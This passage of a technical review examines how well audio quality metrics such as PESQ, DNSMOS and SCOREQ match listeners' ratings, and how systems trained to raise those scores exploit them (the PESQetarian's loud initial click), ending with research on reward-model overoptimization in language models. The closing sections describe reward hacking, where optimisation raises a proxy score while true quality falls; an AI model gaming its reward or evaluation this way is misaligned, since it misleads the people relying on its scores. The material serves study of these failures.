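If both standard deviations are 20 points and the true correlation is 0.80, the measured correlation would be 0.75 with seven ratings per recording, as in Mack and colleagues' study, and 0.77 with 15, as in Lechler and colleagues' study. The difference is small, and it would favor PESQ in Lechler and colleagues' study, so it can't explain why PESQ did worse there.

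Differences in bandwidth may also explain part of the 35-point spread among codecs with the same PESQ score. Wideband PESQ analyses nothing above 8 kHz, so losing higher frequencies does not lower a codec's score. Mack and colleagues' listeners compared every codec with an original that extended to 12 kHz, and eight of the 17 settings had no content above 8 kHz. For the reference-based metrics, however, the researchers reduced the original to each codec's own sampling rate. Listeners could therefore mark down missing high frequencies that the metrics could not detect.

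All three studies correlated scores for single recordings, while ITU's original benchmark for PESQ averaged them by test condition. Averaging can raise the correlation considerably. Leschanowsky and colleagues compared their rhyme-test results with STOI, a reference-based measure of intelligibility. The correlation was 0.595 with separate scores for each codec, word list and speaker's sex, and 0.958 after they averaged over word lists and sexes. STOI ranked the codecs well but missed most of the finer differences. PESQ's correlation of 0.935 in the ITU benchmark is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much accuracy it loses on neural codecs. The 0.79 that Lechler and colleagues found on conventional codecs is a much better baseline, because they used the same listeners, sentences and calculation for both kinds of codec.

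Their study is also the only one of the three that can reveal an offset between families. The other two support using PESQ for the narrower task of ranking neural codecs that clearly differ in quality. In the first study, PESQ had a rank correlation of 0.721 on clean speech, which means it ordered about 86% of pairs of recordings as listeners did, assuming no ties. Many of those pairs compared a good system with a bad one, so the share would be lower for two similar codecs.

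### Sound with no original

A text-to-speech system starts from a written sentence, and a music generator may start from a short description, so neither has an original recording for PESQ or PEAQ to compare with the output.

A recording of an actor reading the same sentence would be a poor reference for these metrics. Even a second reading by the same actor would score very badly, because people never read a sentence exactly the same way twice. PESQ would count many of the differences in pitch, pace and emphasis as damage, and PEAQ would fail because it needs near-perfect alignment.

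These metrics can still grade one stage of a speech generator. Many systems first produce a compact description of the sound and then turn it into a waveform with a separate decoder, such as Vocos. To test the decoder alone, an engineer can encode a real recording, decode it and score the result against the original. A good score does not show that the full system pronounces words correctly or puts the stress in the right place.

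Reports that PEAQ has graded "AI-generated audio" need checking for this reason. Xie and colleagues give an example, but the study they cite concerns a neural codec, whose output can be compared with an original.

Metrics are usually less reliable without the original recording. In Mack and colleagues' test, SCOREQ's correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.81 without it. In Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's test, the correlation for NORESQA-MOS, which predicts a rating without an exact reference, fell from 0.871 on clean speech to 0.124 on speech with background sound, and the correlation for DNSMOS fell from 0.683 to −0.073. Without the original, a program can't directly check whether music behind a voice belongs there or is a fault. DNSMOS was designed for noise-removal software, where background sound is usually the problem.

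A neural codec could also be used to measure speech quality. *On the Relation Between Speech Quality and Quantized Latent Representations* (2025) derives a quality measure from the compact code inside such a codec, but presents it only as a promising starting point for better measures.

There are also few good ratings of generated music to test metrics against. Biswas and Villemoes (2025) note in *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* that three of the available collections either lack the full range of frequencies or contain MP3 artifacts. Such faults make it hard to tell whether a metric's score reflects the generator or the file format.

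### Distances between embeddings

Researchers often grade generated audio by comparing a collection of it with a collection of good recordings, so no generated clip needs an original to be compared with. A trained neural network turns each short stretch of sound in both collections into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The researchers then measure how far apart the two sets of embeddings are.

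The best-known measure is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). It uses only the mean $\mu$ of each set and its covariance $\Sigma$, which records how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together:

$$\mathrm{FAD}^2 = \lVert \mu_X - \mu_Y \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_X + \Sigma_Y - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_X \Sigma_Y}\right)$$

Here $X$ is the reference collection, $Y$ is the generated one, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For a reference set with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and a generated set with mean 6 and standard deviation 4, that gives $1 + 4 = 5$, so the distance is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

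FAD doesn't measure any other difference between the two sets. Suppose half the reference embeddings are 3 and half are 7, so their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2. A generated set that forms a bell curve around 5 with the same standard deviation would have a distance of zero, although most of its values would lie where the reference set has none.

An alternative, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), avoids this by comparing individual embeddings:

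$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for two similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel. The user must choose how quickly $k$ falls with distance, and a poor choice can hide real differences or exaggerate trivial ones.

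Neither measure has a mapping fitted to human ratings, so neither can suffer from an outdated one. The network that makes the embeddings still has to respond to the differences that people hear. Biswas and Villemoes tested this on a USAC listening test of single-channel sound at 8 to 24 kbit/s, and compared each processed recording with its own original. These are some of the Pearson correlations with listeners' ratings, as absolute values:

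| Network that makes the embeddings | FAD | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (neural codec) | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| DAC at 16 kbit/s (neural codec) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DACe (their improved version of DAC) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| CLAP (trained on sounds and descriptions) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CLAP LAION, music version | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenL3, music version with 128 bands | 0.84 | 0.73 |

With the same formula and recordings, the result for FAD ranges from 0.38 to 0.85 depending on the network. Choosing the network is therefore partly a form of calibration, and choosing well requires human ratings. The best network on this test may not be the best on others. Biswas and Villemoes cite research in which FAD with the same music version of CLAP LAION performed poorly at grading separated vocals, and other work that found MMD better than FAD.

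Their test was also easier than the real task, because every recording had an original and the damage came from conventional codecs. They treated it as a minimum requirement, arguing that embeddings that fail to match listeners' judgments here are unlikely to work without an original. Passing the test does not show that a distance can rank music generators. Even a distance that ranked them correctly on sound quality would miss other failures, because it compares whole collections. A generator whose outputs matched none of the requests could still get an excellent FAD if those outputs, as a collection, resembled the reference music.

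## Predictors learned directly from human ratings

PEAQ and PESQ combine a model of hearing with a small number of fitted weights. DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ are neural networks that learn almost everything from rated recordings, including which features of a sound matter. If its training material is varied enough, such a network might detect flaws that the designers of PEAQ and PESQ never considered. But it has less built-in knowledge to rely on when the material is unlike its training data.

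### What the networks learn from

The four predictors were trained on quite different recordings. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) lists the training material for the first three, and *SCOREQ* (Ragano, Skoglund and Hines, 2024) describes the material for the fourth.

| Predictor | Input to the part that learns from ratings | Rated training material |
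|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | Spectrogram | Noisy speech, before and after noise removal |
| NISQA | Spectrogram | Speech with codec damage, noise and lost packets |
| UTMOS | Recording, through a pretrained speech network | Synthetic speech and converted voices |
| SCOREQ | Recording, through a pretrained speech network | Simulated telephone damage or, in a separate version, synthetic speech |

The ratings are usually mean opinion scores from small groups of listeners. UTMOS was trained on BVCC, the listening test of 187 speech-synthesis and voice-conversion systems that Cooper and Yamagishi later repeated with fewer systems. BVCC has eight ratings per recording, while NISQA's training set has about five.

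SSL-MOS is a simple design that many researchers use as a baseline. As *MOS-Bench* (Huang, Cooper and Toda, 2024) describes it, most of the model is a network such as wav2vec 2.0 that has already learned from unrated speech, for instance by predicting hidden stretches from the sound around them. This network turns each short frame of a recording into a list of numbers, and a small added layer turns each list into a score. The average score over all frames is the predicted MOS. Training then adjusts both parts to reduce the average absolute error $|y-\hat{y}|$, where $y$ is the listeners' MOS and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. Most other no-reference predictors minimise the squared error $(y-\hat{y})^2$, according to Ragano and colleagues, which penalises a miss of one point four times as heavily as a miss of half a point.

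### No hearing model to fall back on

When the material changes, PEAQ's masked threshold still roughly indicates what people can hear, and researchers can fit a new mapping to the same measurements. In a learned predictor, the ratings shape both the mapping and the front end. The spectrograms in DNSMOS and NISQA space frequencies roughly as the ear does, but the networks learn the rest. Pretraining on unrated speech teaches a network what speech is like, but not necessarily which errors people notice.

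A network can also predict its training ratings well just by recognising a type of damage, such as lost packets, if most recordings with that damage have low ratings. Ragano and colleagues found signs of this when they trained wav2vec 2.0 with the squared error and examined how it represented recordings of damaged internet calls. The recordings tended to cluster by type of damage, and their distance from clean speech in the network's representation correlated with their MOS at only 0.53. A predictor like this has little basis for scoring a type of damage absent from its training data.

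Torcoli and colleagues tested an extreme case, a network that estimates PESQ's score without the original recording. Its scores had a 0.97 correlation with PESQ's on speech processed by codecs and noise suppression, the kind of material it was trained on. But their correlation with listeners' ratings was very low in almost all of the 14 listening tests of audio coding and source separation, where PESQ itself did fairly well. Torcoli and colleagues conclude that a change of material harms a purely data-driven method much more than one with PESQ's perceptual steps.

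The comparison is not quite fair, because PESQ used the original recordings and the imitator did not. Many of the tests also contained music, which was absent from the imitator's training data. Ragano and colleagues tested another no-reference imitator of PESQ on speech alone, and its correlations with listeners' ratings ranged from 0.36 for reverberant speech to 0.88 for simulated telephone damage. So imitation can work on material similar to the training data, but the 0.97 did not indicate how badly the first network would do on other material.

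### SCOREQ's training by comparison

SCOREQ's loss function is designed to make the network arrange recordings by quality instead of by type of damage. It compares three recordings at a time: an anchor $a$, a recording $p$ with a MOS close to the anchor's, and a recording $n$ with a MOS further away. If $d$ is the distance between two recordings in the network's representation, each trio adds

$$d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m$$

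to the loss, where $m$ is a small margin. Trios that the network already has in the right order don't count.

Suppose three recordings have a MOS of 4.5, 2.0 and 1.5. With the best one as the anchor, the 2.0 recording should be closer to it than the 1.5 recording is. If their distances from the anchor are instead 0.9 and 0.6, and the margin is 0.2, the trio adds 0.5 to the loss. Training reduces this by moving the 2.0 recording closer to the anchor or the 1.5 recording further away. Each recording in a batch is used as the anchor in turn, and the calculation doesn't use the type of damage. After training, the developers freeze the network and fit one linear layer that converts its representation into a MOS.

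On the internet calls, this raised the correlation between MOS and distance from clean speech from 0.53 to 0.80. Ragano and colleagues also compared three predictors trained on the same simulated telephone damage. These are some of the Pearson correlations with listeners' ratings:

| Test material | NISQA | wav2vec 2.0 with squared error | SCOREQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated telephone damage | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
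| Real phone calls | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reverberant speech | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic speech, set 1 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic speech, set 2 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

All three predictors are about equally good on familiar distortions, so a test on such material could not have shown which one would transfer. The new loss clearly helps on synthetic speech. But on reverberant speech and the first synthetic set, most of the improvement over NISQA came from switching to a pretrained network, since wav2vec 2.0 with the ordinary loss already had much higher correlations than NISQA.

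Transfer in the other direction was weaker. When Ragano and colleagues trained on synthetic speech, the new loss raised the correlation on noise-reduced speech from 0.59 to 0.67 and on reverberant speech from 0.35 to 0.44. SCOREQ's training narrows the gap between familiar and unfamiliar material, but a predictor with a correlation of 0.44 is still of little use.

### The VoiceMOS Challenges

In the VoiceMOS Challenges, teams compete to predict ratings that the organisers have withheld. The organisers reported the results in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022), *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The main results below are Spearman rank correlations. The correlations for systems compare averages over many recordings. "Typical" means the median of all entries, including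 the organisers' baselines, except in 2023, where it means the published average over teams.

| Year and material | Rated training data for the task | Systems: best | Systems: typical | Recordings: best | Recordings: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English synthetic speech | 4,974 recordings | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2022, Chinese synthetic speech | 136 recordings | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
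| 2023, French synthetic speech, main voice | none | 0.79 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported |
| 2023, French synthetic speech, second voice | none | 0.91 | 0.50 | not reported | not reported |
| 2023, converted singing | none | 0.87 | 0.67 | not reported | not reported |
| 2023, noisy and enhanced Mandarin | a large, similar collection | 0.95 | 0.63 | not reported | not reported |
| 2024, best quarter of the English systems | old ratings only | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
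| 2024, best eighth of the English systems | old ratings only | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 2024, singing | 2,000 recordings | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

For the Chinese speech in 2022, teams could combine the 136 rated recordings with the English ones, and most teams ranked the systems very accurately. The winner also ran its own listening test on 540 recordings that the organisers had supplied without ratings. Absolute scores were harder to predict than rankings. One team had a rank correlation of 0.97 for systems, but its typical error was 0.73 points, compared with 0.17 for the winner.

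The 2023 tasks were closer to everyday use because listeners had not yet rated the French speech or the singing when teams received the recordings. The typical correlation was between 0.50 and 0.67. These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2022, because some sets of systems are easier to rank than others, but the drop is large enough that the missing ratings probably explain much of it.

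The 2023 results also show how hard it is to guess where a predictor will work. The two French tasks differed mainly in the speaker and the amount of speech available for building the voices. UTMOS and SSL-MOS, both unmodified, had rank correlations above 0.5 on one and below 0.35 on the other, while three teams did much better on the second. Cooper and colleagues suspect that reverberation in the second speaker's recordings caused the difference. Singing seems much further from ordinary speech, and no team reported training on it, but it had the highest average correlation of the four tasks.

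Ratings of similar material did not remove every error. For the noisy Mandarin speech, teams had a large rated collection with the same types of noise, but only five reported using it, which may explain the low average. Two of the five noise-removal methods in the test were new. Several teams' predictions were too high for both new methods when the noise was babble, and several were too low for one of them with other noises. Using these predictors to compare a new noise-removal method with an old one could therefore still give the wrong answer.

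In another 2024 task, teams had 60 rated recordings of real noisy speech and had to grade simulated noisy speech. Listeners rated the speech, the background and the overall quality separately. For overall quality, the best team's Pearson correlation was 0.713, compared with 0.638 for a version of DNSMOS trained on 75 hours of rated audio. With a pretrained network, a few dozen relevant ratings can evidently be as useful as a much larger general collection. But for speech quality, no entry's correlation was above 0.30. A high correlation for overall quality may therefore mostly reflect how well a predictor detects background noise.

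### The AudioMOS Challenge

In 2025 the competition added music and other sounds (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025*). In one task, music experts rated clips from 31 text-to-music models, and the organisers randomly divided the clips into training and test sets. *ASTAR-NTU solution to AudioMOS Challenge 2025 Track1* (Ritter-Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, in which a single model ranked the generators with a correlation of 0.991 for musical quality and 0.952 for how well the music matched the request, compared with about 0.82 and 0.72 for the baseline. The model was tested on generators it had already encountered in training, so these high correlations are weak evidence of how well it would grade a new one.

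A second task did test transfer, from natural to synthetic sound. Teams were given 2,950 rated clips of natural speech, music and sound effects, and had to grade output from 36 generators. Most teams beat a baseline trained on 500 hours of rated audio, although most used only the supplied clips. A larger set of ratings therefore does not always produce a better predictor.

### Seventeen test sets for one design

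Competition entries differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one transfers better than another. MOS-Bench offers a more controlled comparison. It is a collection of eight training sets and 17 test sets, with synthetic speech, singing, noise and phone calls in several languages. Huang and colleagues trained the SSL-MOS design on each training set in turn and then on all eight together. These are some of the average results for single recordings:

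| Training set | Type of speech | Rank correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMOS | Synthetic, one voice | 0.380 | 1.192 |
| BVCC | Synthetic, many systems | 0.598 | 1.141 |
| PSTN | Phone calls | 0.624 | 0.737 |
| NISQA | Many kinds of damage | 0.631 | 0.642 |
| All eight | Mixed | 0.692 | 0.440 |

Variety in the training data mattered more than its size or its resemblance to the test material. SOMOS has 14,100 training recordings, more than any other set except PSTN, yet training on it produced the worst rankings. All its synthetic voices imitate the same speaker, and the same program generates their final waveforms. Training on synthetic speech gave no clear advantage on synthetic test sets. Training on a random tenth of the pooled data gave a smaller average error than training on any single set of about the same size.

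Pooling raised the average correlation from 0.631 to 0.692, which is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.039$). Part of the gain may not be transfer, because seven of the 17 test sets come from the same collections as the training sets, and pooling makes more of the test material similar to the training data. Some test recordings have only one or two ratings, so even an excellent predictor could not reach a correlation near 1 on them. Correlations also varied widely between test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the pooled model.

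### One recording, two correct ratings

Even a metric that perfectly predicted the training panel's ratings would mispredict some other panels' ratings, because a mean opinion score (MOS) depends partly on the other systems in the test.

A predictor that receives only the recording must give it the same score whatever the test. If two tests give it ratings $y_1$ and $y_2$, the score with the smallest squared error is the midpoint, and the typical error is then

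$$\frac{|y_1-y_2|}{2}$$

The largest gap cited here from Cooper and Yamagishi's experiment is 1.28 points, so no predictor can have a typical error below 0.64 across the two tests, however well it is trained. Comparing with an original recording would not help, because the missing information is about the other systems in the test. In effect, the listening test causes a relation shift without any change in the sound.

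The 2024 task on the best English systems shows how this affects a real predictor. Huang and colleagues used the new ratings that Cooper and Yamagishi had collected for old BVCC recordings. SSL-MOS, trained on the original ratings, had a typical error of 0.38 points for systems in the 2022 test and 1.00 for the best quarter with the new ratings. Some of the increase may be because good systems were already harder to score in 2022. But the recordings were from the same collection, and SSL-MOS had trained on many of the systems.

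Rankings within one test are much less affected, because listeners who become stricter mark down most systems together. Two teams ranked the best quarter with a correlation of 0.94. One had run its own listening test on the better half of the systems, while the other said it had used only the supplied training data. All teams could also check their predictions on a leaderboard based on new ratings of other recordings from the better half. Most still had trouble ranking the best eighth, where systems differ little in quality, and developers of a new voice usually need to compare systems at that level.

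Datasets rated by different panels are also harder to pool, since similar recordings may have conflicting ratings. AlignNet is meant to solve this by learning a separate rating scale for each dataset, but the user then has to choose a scale for each new recording. In the MOS-Bench experiments, Huang and colleagues used the scale of the most similar training recording. For Chinese synthetic speech, this was usually the scale of a Chinese collection of damaged conference calls. AlignNet's average correlation was 0.640, below the 0.692 from simple pooling. Huang and colleagues suggest that conflicts between their datasets may be minor, but the datasets share too little speech to check. The BVCC recordings, which listeners rated again alongside different recordings, are stronger evidence that the conflicts can be large.

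The AudioMOS Challenge tested a related problem, predicting ratings when sampling rates are mixed. Teams received ratings from three separate tests, at 16,000, 24,000 and 48,000 samples per second, and had to predict listeners' ratings in a test that mixed all three rates. The errors were largest at 16,000, the rate that researchers have studied most. All eight predictors ranked the two hardest conditions at that rate, one of which was natural speech, lower than listeners did. Tests of neural codecs often mix sampling rates too, so a predictor that works at each rate separately may still rank the codecs wrongly.

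### Newer predictors and older metrics

Learned predictors have some of the best and some of the worst results on neural codecs. In the study by Mack and colleagues, SCOREQ and UTMOS followed listeners' ratings more closely than PESQ did. NISQA ranked in the middle in that study, and it did much worse than PESQ on neural codecs in the comparison by Lechler and colleagues. SCOREQ's version for damaged speech and NISQA can learn from the same ratings, so training data alone does not determine how well a predictor does. UTMOS may benefit from training on synthetic speech, because speech synthesizers often end with a neural decoder like a codec's, but the MOS-Bench results are a reason to doubt such simple explanations. UTMOSv2 was consistently less accurate than the original UTMOS on Mack and colleagues' 17 codec settings, so newer versions are not always better.

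## Systems trained to raise the score

Most recordings in the studies so far came from systems that had not been trained on the metric under test. Developers also train systems to raise a metric's score. This tests the metric differently, because training searches a huge range of possible outputs for the ones that score highest. Some of those outputs sound better, but others score well only because the metric is wrong about them, and training rewards both equally.

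Listening tests on ordinary systems can easily miss these weak spots. A new codec's distortions arise independently of the metric, but training a system to raise its score pushes its outputs towards audio that the metric overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

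### The PESQetarian

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, showed how badly this can go with PESQ. They worked on speech enhancement, which removes noise from speech, and used VoiceBank-DEMAND (VB-DMD), a popular benchmark of clean speech mixed with noise. They trained the same network design in several ways. One version learned to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean waveform. Another, the PESQetarian, learned to maximise PESQ. Gradient training can't use the standard PESQ program directly, so they used a close approximation of it.

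These are the average results on the benchmark's test recordings:

| Measure | Noisy input | Trained on waveform error | Trained on PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| DNSMOS | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio (decibels) | 8.4 | 18.8 | −19.8 |
| Intelligibility (ESTOI, 0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Words a speech recogniser got wrong | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

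The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art. But when ten audio experts rated ten of the recordings, they ranked it last, below the untreated noisy speech. Its output contained high-pitched artifacts. The experts preferred the version trained on waveform error, although its PESQ score was a full point lower.

POLQA, DNSMOS and the signal-to-distortion ratio all exposed the problem. POLQA could grade only a little over half the files, partly because it needs at least three seconds of speech, but the 2.4-point gap between the two networks is too large to be explained by the ungraded files. ESTOI, like PESQ, was higher for the PESQetarian's output than for the noisy input, so a researcher who reported only those two metrics would have seen both improve.

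### The loopholes in PESQ

To find out what else training could exploit, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a third version to raise PESQ while minimizing the signal-to-distortion ratio. It learned to start every recording with an extremely loud click. They then added a click without using a network, by setting the first sample of each noisy recording to 666 and leaving the rest unchanged. This raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have earned fourth place on a public leaderboard for the benchmark in June 2024.

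The click works because PESQ adds up the squares of the samples when it matches the two recordings' levels. One huge sample dominates the sum, so PESQ gets the level of the whole recording wrong and severely underestimates the damage. PESQ doesn't penalize the click itself because it fades each frame in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero. Refitting PESQ's mapping to new ratings would be the wrong fix, because the error arises before the program compares the two recordings.

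A less sensitive estimate of the level made the approximate PESQ almost immune to the click, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.973 with those of the real program. However, the PESQetarian also exploited other weaknesses in PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues showed that such weaknesses could be exploited without a network by directly adjusting the samples of six noisy recordings to raise the score. They left the ends of each recording unchanged to rule out the click. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 on average, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. The adjusted recordings contained distortions, and their noise was louder than in the originals.

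These experiments show what can happen when somebody trains a network on PESQ alone, but not how often it happens. The network's random starting weights partly determine which loopholes it learns to exploit, if any. The effect also varies between recordings. The PESQetarian's scores range from 2.49 to 4.55 in the audio examples de Oliveira and colleagues published.

### The correlation of 0.28

Researchers also use PESQ to train practical systems. MetricGAN+, a well-known noise-removal system, learns from a second network that imitates PESQ. *Improved Normalizing Flow-Based Speech Enhancement using an All-pole Gammatone Filterbank* (Strauss, Torcoli and Edler, 2022) compared MetricGAN+ with four systems trained in other ways. Twenty listeners rated eight recordings from each system in a MUSHRA-style test.

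| System | Average PESQ | Listeners' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| MetricGAN+ | 3.13 | 4 |
| CDiffuSE | 2.52 | 3 |
| SE-Flow | 2.41 | 2 |
| SE-Flow-APG | 2.05 | 1 |
| SE-Flow-Mel | 1.63 | 5 |

Torcoli and colleagues later found a Pearson correlation of only 0.28 between PESQ and these listeners' ratings, compared with at least 0.73 in their two tests on dialogue. They attribute the lower correlation to training on PESQ, which raised the score without improving the sound.

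That explanation is probably incomplete. PESQ ranked the best four systems in exactly the reverse of the listeners' order, but only one of them, MetricGAN+, was trained on PESQ. The other three, CDiffuSE, SE-Flow and SE-Flow-APG, would still be in reverse order without it. All three generate new speech from random noise, guided by the noisy recording, so some of the low correlation may come from PESQ's trouble with regenerated sound.

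A second test supports the criticism of MetricGAN+ more directly. In *SEFGAN* (Strauss, Pia and colleagues, 2023), MetricGAN+ had an average PESQ of 2.90, almost the same as three rivals at 2.91 to 2.94, but thirteen expert listeners rated it far below them and even below the muffled anchor. The 2f-model, which nobody had used for training, also scored it at least 11 points below each rival. Both listening tests used only the noisiest recordings. When Strauss and colleagues listened informally to less noisy ones, all the systems sounded about equally good to them.

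### DNSMOS and other learned predictors

DNSMOS has the same problem. Teams in the CHiME-7 challenge had to clean up recordings of real dinner parties. The entry with the best DNSMOS score had been trained on DNSMOS, and it came last among the entries in the listening test, as Close, Hain and Goetze (2024) note in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*. Only one of the four systems that listeners rated improved overall quality over the unprocessed recordings, according to Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues (2024) in *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task*.

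Close and colleagues then varied how much a learned predictor influenced training. Their predictor was good by the usual standard, with its scores averaging a rank correlation of 0.91 with listeners' ratings across three test sets. When they trained a noise-removal network on that predictor alone, the output became meaningless sound, with a PESQ score of 1.43 compared with 1.97 for the noisy input. The predictor scored this output 0.88 out of 1 and clean speech 0.67. When training also rewarded similarity to the clean speech, the networks removed noise properly but added a speech-like sound near the start of the recording, which grew stronger as the predictor's weight increased.

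A predictor with a good record in listening tests can still be unsafe to train on. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one text-to-speech system, each to raise a different score. SCOREQ had been among the best predictors on neural codecs, but training on it ruined the speech. The system's score from UTMOS, which was not used in that training, fell from 4.51 to 1.26, and its Elo rating, calculated from listeners' preferences, fell from 2098 to 1675. A penalty for moving too far from the original system did not prevent the collapse.

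Training on DNSMOS did no clear harm in the same experiment, where the trained system had an Elo rating of 2010, with a margin of error of about 100. But it seemed to cause harm in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), where a noise-removal system's Elo rating fell from 1476 to 1335 after training on DNSMOS alone. On the usual Elo scale, the trained version would win about 31% of comparisons with the original. The risk of harm therefore depends on the system and the training method as well as the metric.

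### How the true score rises and falls

The experiments above mostly compare a system before and after training. Work on language models shows more of what happens in between. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimizing more strongly against a reward model.

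"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of texts, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. The study then optimised against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to raise the proxy's score. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

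They measured how far optimisation had moved the outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the distribution of outputs has not changed. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first term is the early gain and the second is the growing loss. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. For best-of-$n$ selection,

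$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. But their gold model was a network, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between that model's labels and what people want.

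The curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true score may instead rise throughout or fall throughout. In a simple case from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy is wrong by the same constant for every output, so picking the highest score always picks the best output, however many there are. The effect of optimisation depends on whether the errors favour the outputs it finds.

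Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of human data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from and $K$ is the limit on KL, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

They proved this for a simplified model and then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, where the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The rule implies that optimising beyond about $\log M$ doesn't help any further and may do harm. It also implies that extra data helps slowly, because going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. PESQ and PEAQ don't fit this theory exactly, since they also contain a model of hearing, but their small sets of rated recordings are a reason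 to be cautious about optimising hard against them.

### Weak and strong pressure

Choosing the best-scoring of six finished codecs puts weak pressure on a metric. If nobody designed the codecs to raise its score, the main danger is ordinary random error, which makes the winner look better than it is. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this. If true quality and the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is on average

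$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If true quality has a variance of 4 and the metric's error has a variance of 1, a codec that scores 10 points above average is about 8 points better than average. Stricter selection doesn't change that 80% share, so errors of this kind make selection less effective but never lower true quality.

Gradient training changes a system in many small steps, each in a direction that raises the metric's score, and the system's outputs can end up far from any recording in the metric's calibration data. The metric's errors may be much larger there, and they may all raise the score. Gao and colleagues think such errors are the main reason the gold score falls.

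A metric can be misleading even for choosing among finished systems if one of them was trained to raise its score. Anyone who had used PESQ to choose among the five systems in the 2022 listening test would have picked MetricGAN+, which was trained on PESQ and which listeners ranked fourth. Engineers need to know how the candidates were made before they use a metric to choose between them.

### Attempts to make training safer

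One approach is to alternate between training the system and training the metric. For example, the developers of PESQNet, a network that estimates PESQ without the original recording, retrain it as the noise-removal system changes so that the system can't exploit outdated estimates. This keeps PESQNet close to PESQ but can't correct PESQ where it differs from listeners' ratings. New human judgments can correct those errors, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on such judgments brings smaller gains each time.

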